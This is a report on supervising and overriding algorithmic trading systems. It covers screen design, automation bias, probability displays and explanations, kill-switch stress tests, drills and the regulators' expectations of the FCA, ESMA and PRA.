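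People may also ignore useful information on the screen. Guo and colleagues analysed an earlier study of deepfake videos and found that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, while people's own judgements contained about 15%. When people had seen the AI's predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30%.

### A screen for deciding when to stop

A supervisor has more ways to respond than a trader judging one trade. ESMA says a real-time alert may lead a firm to stop using an algorithm altogether, or only for one instrument, market or client. The firm may also cancel orders, withdraw from the market or use the kill switch. The screen therefore has to show how serious a problem is and how far it extends.

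Suppose an algorithm starts buying heavily, and there is a 10% chance that it is faulty. As in the earlier stopping example, a needless stop costs $50,000, and waiting costs $360,000 if the algorithm is faulty. The expected cost is $36,000 for waiting and $45,000 for stopping, so the supervisor should wait.

Now the screen also compares the shares the desk ordered with the shares the algorithm has sent orders for. The two disagree in 90% of faults and 5% of healthy cases. If the supervisor stops the algorithm only when they disagree, the expected costs are:

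- Needless stops: 90% × 5% × $50,000 = $2,250.
- Missed faults: 10% × 10% × $360,000 = $3,600.

The total falls from $36,000 to $5,850, so the comparison is worth $30,150 each time if the supervisor sees it immediately. Each second spent looking for it costs an average of $360, because in 9% of cases a fault that the comparison would reveal is losing $4,000 a second. A one-minute search would therefore cost $21,600 of the $30,150.

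Ecological interface design is a way to design screens that make such relationships visible. Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed it for complex systems such as power plants. An operator watching a water tank should be able to see the flow in, the flow out and the level together. If more water is flowing in than out but the level is falling, there may be a leak or a broken sensor. The operator can notice this without having seen that fault before.

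Orders have a similar balance:

parent order = shares traded + shares in resting orders + shares still to send

For the fund's order of 200,000 shares, the screen might show 75,000 traded, 10,000 resting and 115,000 still to send, which add up to the order size. If the algorithm has already traded 210,000 shares, the total cannot match the order size, whatever the cause.

The analogy is imperfect because water obeys physical laws, while no law fixes how far a share price should move after a piece of news. The approach will probably work best for orders, positions and limits, which the firm can count.

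The next table applies it to an invented algorithm that is buying $2 million of shares a second.

| What the supervisor needs to know | Raw monitor | Redesigned screen |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | "Position 12,000,000" | "$12 million of a $40 million limit" |
| Rate of change | A new position every few seconds | "Rising by $2 million a second. Reaches the limit in 14 seconds." |
| Orders in and out | A scrolling list of child orders | "Desk ordered $6 million. Algorithm has sent $15 million." |
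| Missing data | The last known profit, still on display | "Profit unknown: no prices for 9 seconds" |
| Consequences | Buttons labelled "Pause" and "Kill" | "Pause: cancels $3 million of orders, leaves a $12 million position. Kill desk: also stops a $5 million hedge halfway." |

At $12 million, the algorithm has used less than a third of its limit, so it looks safe if the supervisor sees only its exposure. But its rate of buying shows that the supervisor has only 14 seconds, and the order comparison shows that the algorithm has already gone wrong. Knight's monitor did not even display the limit.

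The screen should show missing data differently from real values, for example as an empty field with a short reason. A zero, the last known value or a −1, as at Citigroup, can be mistaken for a real figure. If the supervisor's decision depends on the missing figure, the screen should also show a recommended conservative response, such as pausing the algorithm until prices return.

### Showing a probability, advice or both

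Experiments on weather forecasts have tested how people use probabilities when one mistake costs more than the other. In a task that LeClerc describes, participants decide each day whether to salt a town's roads. Salting costs $1,000, and not salting brings a $6,000 penalty if the temperature falls to freezing. Salting is worthwhile once the chance of freezing exceeds 1,000 / 6,000, or 16.7%. In one version, 304 people recruited from university psychology courses each made 120 of these decisions. LeClerc varied how accurate the forecasts were and whether they included probabilities or explicit advice.

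Across these and related experiments, LeClerc found that people made better decisions when forecasts included their uncertainty, although the best way to express it depended on the situation. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports the same conclusion, and also that showing uncertainty reduces the harm from inaccurate forecasts. *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) adds that people trust a forecast more when it gives a numerical probability, and that they benefit whether or not they have a higher education.

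A probability alone may still mislead. LeClerc cites an earlier road-salting study in which probabilities did not help people when the chance of freezing was low but high enough to justify salt. For example, at a 20% chance, leaving the roads untreated costs $1,200 on average, which is more than the salt costs. But 20% sounds unlikely, and salting at that level will usually turn out to have been unnecessary.

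If the screen shows only a 20% chance of a fault, the trader may wait, even if the stopping rule justifies a stop at 12%.

Advice alone also has problems. LeClerc notes that 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders did not comply before Hurricane Ike in 2008, even though the authorities had warned of "certain death". Many things besides the wording could explain this, including how hard it was to leave. Joslyn recommends presenting uncertainty to fit the user's decision goal. This suggests showing a trader the probability next to the threshold for stopping, such as "20% chance of a fault. Stop above 12%."

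### Why explanations often fail

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether showing people how a model works helps them catch its mistakes. They ran four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, in which participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some could see how the model calculated the price, while others saw only its inputs and prediction. The model used either two features of the apartment or all eight, but everybody saw the same eight features.

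The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including some who had no model. Having a model helped considerably on ordinary apartments. People who saw a transparent model with two features were better at predicting its output than people who saw an opaque model with eight features, but they did not follow it more closely. On average, people who saw a model would have done better to accept its predictions.

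The results were worse for an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for how few bedrooms there were, so its price was far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

Later experiments suggest that the calculation distracted people from the odd apartment. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those with the transparent model corrected its mistakes better than participants had in the earlier experiments. When the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of transparency essentially disappeared. This suggests that a message such as "The share split in two yesterday" would be more useful to the fund than a list of feature weights.

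Bansal and colleagues tested AI explanations with 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and law school admission questions. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, which was not significantly different.

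The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the admission questions, explaining the AI's top answer made people less accurate when the AI was mistaken. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes on them were obvious. Explanations written by a person did not solve the problem, and neither did arguing for a second answer when the AI was unsure.

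Both studies give firms reason to test an explanation before relying on it, especially because people may feel more confident after reading one. But neither study shows that explanations are always useless. Most participants were online workers without professional knowledge, and an experienced trader might spot a bad reason that they missed.

### Asking people to think first

Changing when people see the model's advice can also reduce automation bias. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements but misidentified that ingredient a quarter of the time.

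Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to request the suggestion, make their own choice first or wait 30 seconds. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove.

| Display | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
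| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Design that prompts people to think first | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the share of people who followed it fell from 64% to 48% with the prompts. But people without the AI still did much better on those questions. The prompts barely changed overall accuracy, so their value depends on how expensive it is to follow bad advice. People who enjoy demanding mental tasks benefited more on average. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

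A 30-second delay would be dangerous in an emergency, but it makes more sense for decisions about a model's trades that aren't urgent. When the firm refers an unusual trade to a trader, the screen could prompt the trader for their own judgement before showing the model's forecast.

### Small changes at Zara

A field study suggests that the display can also help people who distrust a model. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied managers at the fashion retailer Zara, who received price recommendations from an algorithm during clearance sales. IESE, one of the business schools behind the study, reports that managers who followed the recommendations in a pilot increased clearance revenue by almost 6%. Zara then introduced the system across its stores and franchises.

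Managers later ignored the system's recommendations, sometimes more than half the time. They cut prices when it advised leaving them unchanged, or cut them further than it advised. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute this to a lack of trust, which makes people stick with what they already do.

According to UCLA Anderson Review, Zara's managers followed the algorithm more after "small changes on the information presented", which emphasised the goal of higher revenue. Zara did not have to redesign the algorithm's calculations. IESE reports that clearer feedback on managers' own revenue had the greatest effect on those who had ignored the system most.

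The study covered real decisions in seven clearance campaigns, so it is more relevant to firms than a short online experiment. But following a model more often helps only if its recommendations are good. A trading screen that showed yesterday's profit beside each recommendation could encourage people to follow a model that had merely been lucky. Showing the average result over a long period, along with its uncertainty, would be better.

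### The case for raw output

A redesigned panel depends on its designer's assumptions. If another fund's trading costs are 0.010% instead of 0.015%, the same 57% forecast gives it an expected gain of €96 on €8 million. Both funds can use the raw probability, but the advice "do not buy" is right only for the fund with higher costs. A trader may also have a reason to buy that the panel leaves out, such as hedging another position.

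This is a reason to show the probability and let the trader change the assumptions. The panel could let the trader edit the cost and update the expected result immediately. The firm should keep its hard limits out of editable fields, because traders could use those fields to weaken a control.

ESMA does not count a program as algorithmic trading if it only informs a trader of an opportunity and the execution is not algorithmic either. A panel that also fills in the order's quantity may bring the firm under the algorithmic trading rules.

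Translating probabilities into expected results can also hide a fault. Suppose an input freezes and the model gives exactly 57% for 300 different shares. Each share has its own trading costs and typical price moves, so the redesigned panels would show 300 different, plausible results. A developer looking at the raw probabilities would see the repetition at once.

The apartment experiments weaken this argument for ordinary users, since seeing the model's workings made them worse at catching a large mistake. The experiments do not settle the question for developers, who know what normal output looks like and have time to investigate. A program can also check for repeated values and alert the trader, but it can catch only the faults that somebody has thought of.

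A clear recommendation can be too easy to accept. A large green "Buy" button would save the trader effort, but it would also tempt them to stop checking the recommendation. Showing raw numbers does not reliably prevent this, because people can also defer to a probability or an explanation. The firm can at least make every action equally prominent and show the expected result of each.

### Layered displays

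A layered display is a reasonable compromise. The main screen shows the actions, their consequences and any warnings. One click opens the assumptions and the main reasons for the forecast, and another opens the raw output. Different users can start at different layers.

| User | Decision | Need for raw output |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | Accept, reduce or reject a trade | Occasional, when a forecast looks wrong |
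| Independent risk staff | Pause or stop an algorithm | Little during an incident, more in the review afterwards |
| Developer | Find and repair a fault | Constant, with the inputs and model version |
| Validator, who independently checks the model | Approve, restrict or reject a model | Constant, across thousands of forecasts |
| Compliance staff | Judge whether the firm understands and controls the model | Usually through an explanation from technical staff |

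Regulation gives firms another reason to keep the lower layers. ESMA expects trading algorithms to be explainable and says firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. It bases this on the RTS 6 requirement that compliance staff understand, at least in general terms, how the firm's algorithms work. Those staff must also be in continuous contact with people with detailed technical knowledge. A firm that kept only the translated panel and discarded the raw output would find it hard to explain a decision later, though none of this requires every trader to see feature weights before every trade.

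None of the experiments described here tested a layered trading screen, so the case for one is an inference from their combined results. The main weakness of a layered screen is that people under pressure may never open the lower layers. For that reason, anything that could change a decision in the next minute belongs on the main screen, such as a missing price or an input outside the range of the model's training data.

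## Testing an override design before and after it goes live

In 2022, Citigroup's monitoring software produced 284 alerts within six seconds, and nobody escalated them. A test of the alerts alone would have passed, so a firm has to test each part of its design, then the whole system, and then the people who use it. It makes sense to start with cheap, safe tests and move towards realistic ones.

The PRA (2018) expects a competent team that did not write the code to run the tests, since developers tend to test for faults they have already thought of. It also expects firms to document any material differences between the test and live systems.

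### Each function alone

The simplest tests check one function at a time. For the fund's hard limit of €20 million per order, a tester sends an order for €19.9 million, which should pass, and one for €20.1 million, which the control should reject. The tester then tries awkward inputs, such as a missing price, a price of −1, or a share with no size limit. FIA says systems should block orders in any instrument without such a limit. The tester also checks that the kill switch stops one algorithm while the others keep running, and that users without permission cannot operate it.

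A computer can repeat hundreds of these tests after every change to the code, but the tests cannot show whether the functions work together or whether the limits are sensible. For example, a control can pass its tests while enforcing a €20 million limit that should have been €2 million.

Firms also have to run conformance tests, which check that their systems exchange messages correctly with a venue's systems. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that some firms ran many more tests than the venue required, while others had poorly defined procedures and poor records. Passing shows that the venue can process a firm's cancellation message, but not that the firm could cancel thousands of orders in an emergency.

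### A full stop under heavy load

Next, the firm simulates a complete stop while its systems are under heavy load. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires an annual stress test at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The test covers the kill switch, pre-trade controls, monitoring and trading algorithms, and it must not affect live trading.

Suppose a firm's gateway can send 4,000 messages a second. On a quiet day the firm has 400 resting orders, and the gateway sends all the cancellations in a tenth of a second. On a busy day the firm has 12,000 resting orders, and 8,000 new orders are waiting in the gateway's queue. If the gateway works through the queue first, it spends two seconds sending the market new orders that the block on new orders should have discarded, and it doesn't send the last cancellation until five seconds have passed. A test on a quiet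 day would miss this fault because the queue would be empty.

The PRA also expects firms to measure the delays between different parts of the system. A position limit is of little use if the figures it relies on arrive late, as Knight's did in heavy trading.

Some firms in the FCA's review invented their stress scenarios, some replayed historical periods of market stress, and some did both. The better firms quickly added new episodes of stress to their test data, but other firms' simulations lacked sophistication or covered too few scenarios. Even with more data, recorded prices in a replay do not react to the firm's own orders. If a faulty algorithm sells $180 million of shares in a replay, the price moves exactly as it did on the day.

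### A small stop in the live market

A live test can find problems that a simulation misses, such as an expired password or a session ID that the exchange's switch does not recognise. The FCA found that firms sent small pilot trades to the live market and examined them closely before using an algorithm at full size. A firm can test its kill switch the same way.

The fund could place ten orders for five shares each at €40, then press the switch. Even if every order trades, it owns only €2,000 of shares. The test passes if the exchange's records show no live orders and the gateway rejects the next order. The fund should then repeat the test through each backup route, including the telephone.

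This test shows that the real permissions and connections work. It gives little evidence of how the override would perform under heavy load, and none of whether staff would notice a fault, because they know when the test will start.

### What to measure

For a drill, the firm needs measures and pass marks that it has chosen in advance.

| Measure | Definition | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first faulty order until a person or an automatic control recognises the fault | Starting the clock at the first alert, which hides a late alert |
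| Time to stop | From that recognition until the exchange's records show no live orders | Stopping the clock when somebody presses the button |
| Orders executed after the command | Number and value of orders that trade after the stop command | Relying on the firm's own records |
| Residual exposure | Unwanted holdings and missing hedges once no orders are live | Letting purchases and sales of different shares cancel out |
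| Needless stops | Share of stops that hit a healthy algorithm | Aiming for zero |
| Soft blocks overridden | Share of soft blocks that traders override | Treating every override as a mistake |
| Alerts acted on | Share of alerts that lead to a recorded check or action | Counting an alert because somebody closed it |

A desk that never makes a needless stop is probably waiting too long to stop, because the stopping rule described earlier sometimes justifies stopping even when a fault is unlikely.

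For both times, the slowest result matters more than the average. If nine stops take ten seconds and one takes ten minutes, the average is 69 seconds, which is far from any of the actual times.

### An unannounced drill

In a drill, staff respond to a planted fault without knowing that it is a test. The test orders go to a simulated exchange but appear on the usual screens. A controller watches the staff and can end the drill immediately, for instance if somebody is about to place a real hedge against a simulated position or if real trouble starts in the market.

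A drill should include healthy trading activity as well as a fault, or staff will be able to do well by stopping everything. It should also take place at an awkward time, such as a handover.

In this invented drill, the desk's usual risk monitor is on leave. When the shift changes at 13:00, a test algorithm has bought all the shares it was meant to buy but keeps sending five $10,000 orders a second. A second algorithm is also buying heavily, but staff should leave it alone because it has a large order to fill. The trader also receives two soft-block warnings, one about a large but correct order and one about an order ten times too big.

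- **13:00:00:** The first algorithm sends its first faulty order.
- **13:00:04:** An alert goes to the absent monitor's screen, where nobody sees it.
- **13:00:45:** A second alert reaches the deputy.
- **13:00:50:** The deputy recognises the fault and calls the trader.
- **13:01:20:** The trader presses the kill switch for that algorithm, which has sent 400 faulty orders. Of these, 390 have traded and ten are live.
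- **13:01:26:** The simulated exchange shows no live orders. Three of the last ten traded before their cancellations arrived.

| Measure | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 30 seconds | 50 seconds | Fail |
| Time to stop | 45 seconds | 36 seconds | Pass |
| Orders executed after the command | At most 5 | 3, worth $30,000 | Pass |
| Residual exposure | At most $3.75 million | $3.93 million | Fail |
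| Needless stops | At most a brief pause of the healthy algorithm | None | Pass |
| Soft blocks overridden | Only the one on the correct order | 1 of 2, on the correct order | Pass |
| Alerts acted on | All, within 30 seconds | 5 of 6 | Fail |

The pass mark for residual exposure follows from the two time limits, since 75 seconds of buying at $50,000 a second comes to $3.75 million.

The kill switch worked, and all three failures were caused by where alerts go when somebody is absent. If the first alert had gone to the deputy, who needed five seconds to understand the second one, the trader could have stopped the algorithm 41 seconds earlier, with a residual exposure of about $1.88 million. The firm should correct the alert routing, then repeat the drill with a different deputy.

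A drill is the best test of whether people can use the design, but it tests only one group on one day. They may guess that it is a drill, or act more boldly than they would with real money at stake. If drills are frequent, somebody may also mistake a real fault for an exercise, so staff should treat every alarm as real until the drill controller tells them otherwise.

### A restart

The firm can continue the drill into a restart. The test team removes one trade from the algorithm's records, so that its recorded position no longer matches the exchange's, and someone tries to restart the algorithm. The system should refuse. Next, a trader without the authority to restart the algorithm tries to do so. The PRA expects the kill switch procedure to name the people who have that authority, and this second attempt tests whether the system enforces the list.

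Once the team has corrected the records and an authorised person has approved the restart, the algorithm should resume with low limits, without rebuying anything it already holds. The test cannot show whether staff would find the cause of a real fault, because the test team created this fault.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a kill switch has passed 30 tests without a failure. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of 30 passes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest failure rate that the record cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

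(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 9.5%

A switch that fails almost one time in ten could still have produced this record. The rule of three, a quick approximation, divides three by the number of tests, which here gives 10%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate not ruled out | Time needed at one test a month |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% | 10 months |
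| 30 | 9.5% | 2½ years |
| 100 | 3% | Over 8 years |
| 300 | 1% | 25 years |

With one failure in the 30 tests, the upper limit rises to about 15%.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the tests are independent and resemble real incidents. Running the same test on the same code thirty times provides little more evidence than running it once. If the firm changes the switch's logic after the twentieth test, only the last ten apply to the current version.

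Testing only in calm markets is a bigger problem. Suppose the switch always works when trading is quiet but fails half the time under heavy load, and 80% of real incidents happen under heavy load. It would pass every quiet test but fail in 40% of incidents.

A firm can learn more from each test by recording how close the system came to failing. It could raise the load beyond the required twice the normal peak until the stop fails. If stopping takes two seconds at the normal peak, five at double that load and 40 at triple, the danger probably begins somewhere between double and triple. Repeated passes at the normal peak would not have shown this.

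### What regulators found and expect

The FCA's 2025 review found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms, but unclear ownership at some. Many firms ran the controls inside their own gateway, so an order that breached them could not leave. Some inventories of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them, and some policies were out of date. At some firms, compliance staff understood the controls poorly.

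The FCA based its findings on the firms' self-assessments, validation reports and other documents, a data request and meetings, so "adequate" probably refers more to design and records than to how staff would perform in a drill. The missing names matter because during an incident somebody has to find the person who can stop the algorithm. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had asked two of the firms for attestations, which it uses to make sure that firms make progress, and had sent no further data requests since the review.

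The findings may not apply to banks, which often run older and more complicated systems. The FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026) lists algorithmic trading controls among the key areas for making banks more resilient.

ESMA's 2026 briefing says firms should consider retesting after changes such as entering a new market, adding a data feed, retraining a model, or altering kill switch logic, alert triggers or thresholds. Firms should also test their pre-trade controls after any incident suggesting they are not working as designed.

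The trigger counts that ESMA expects are more useful when firms break them down by algorithm. If a price limit triggers 40 times in a month and one algorithm accounts for 36 of them, that algorithm probably needs attention rather than the limit.

Real-time monitoring should include the alerts from these controls. The firm should also test whether risk staff are independent of the trader, as ESMA requires, because an organisation chart is weak evidence of independence. In a drill, it could ask the trader to insist that the faulty algorithm is behaving normally. If the risk monitor gives way, the monitoring is not independent in practice.

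### Keeping the design up to date

A design that passed its tests can get worse even if nobody changes the kill switch. Temporary limits, like Citigroup's 15% threshold, need an owner as well as a review date. A nightly comparison with the approved settings, like the one suggested for Two Sigma's models, would also catch unapproved changes to limits. The PRA expects a firm's inventory of controls to include those it sets at an exchange, which are easy to forget because they are outside the firm's own systems.

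Staff absence needs similar planning. If only one person can use the kill switch and is available for 95% of 2,000 trading hours a year, 100 hours have no cover. An equally available deputy would cut this to five hours, but only if their absences are unrelated. Public holidays and team meetings take both away at once. RTS 6 requires firms to plan for staff being unavailable and to test their continuity arrangements every year. Firms must also test periodically whether the right people can reach each other, including outside trading hours. The deputy needs a working login and the same alerts, and should take part in drills.

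Retraining a model can leave its existing limits too loose to catch a malfunction. Suppose an algorithm normally sends 200 orders a second and has a limit of 300. If the retrained model normally sends only 20, a malfunction could raise its order rate tenfold without reaching the limit. Before release, the firm can run both versions on the same market data, compare their order rates, order sizes and positions, and recalibrate the controls.

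A firm should compare the new model with both the previous version and the last version it fully tested. If the average order grows by 5% at each monthly retraining, every comparison with the previous month looks harmless, but after a year the orders are 80% larger. The PRA similarly warns firms against splitting a significant change into small ones that receive less rigorous tests. Some firms in the FCA's review looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial.

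### A checklist for an assessor

The assessor should choose a few controls at random and ask staff to demonstrate them, since the written procedure may no longer match the system.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns each control and may change it? | Inventory with the owner, current setting and permitted range | The owner is a shared mailbox or has left the firm |
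| Who can stop and restart trading? | Named staff, compared with the permissions in the live system | Somebody on the list cannot log in |
| Can the firm stop one algorithm alone? | A small live stop, confirmed by the exchange's records | The only proof is the firm's own screen |
| Does a stop work under heavy load? | Test at twice the highest volumes of the last six months | The test left out the kill switch or monitoring |
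| Do people notice faults in time? | Records of unannounced drills, including handovers and deputies | The same staff take part every time |
| Who ran the tests? | Names of testers and developers, and known differences from the live system | Developers approved their own work |
| Can risk staff overrule a trader? | Reporting lines, and a case in which they did | Risk staff see alerts but need the trader to act |
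| Which controls trigger, and what happens next? | Counts by control and algorithm, with a sample of overrides and closed alerts | A control never triggers and nobody has tested it |
| Which limits are temporary? | List with owners, reasons and review dates | A review date has passed |
| What has changed since the last test? | Change log that includes model retraining, with matching retests | Many small changes and no full retest |
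| Is a restart safe? | Test in which the system refused to start with mismatched records | The firm has tested only the stop |
| What happened after a failed test? | Record of the repair and a repeat of the same test | The firm closed the issue without testing again |
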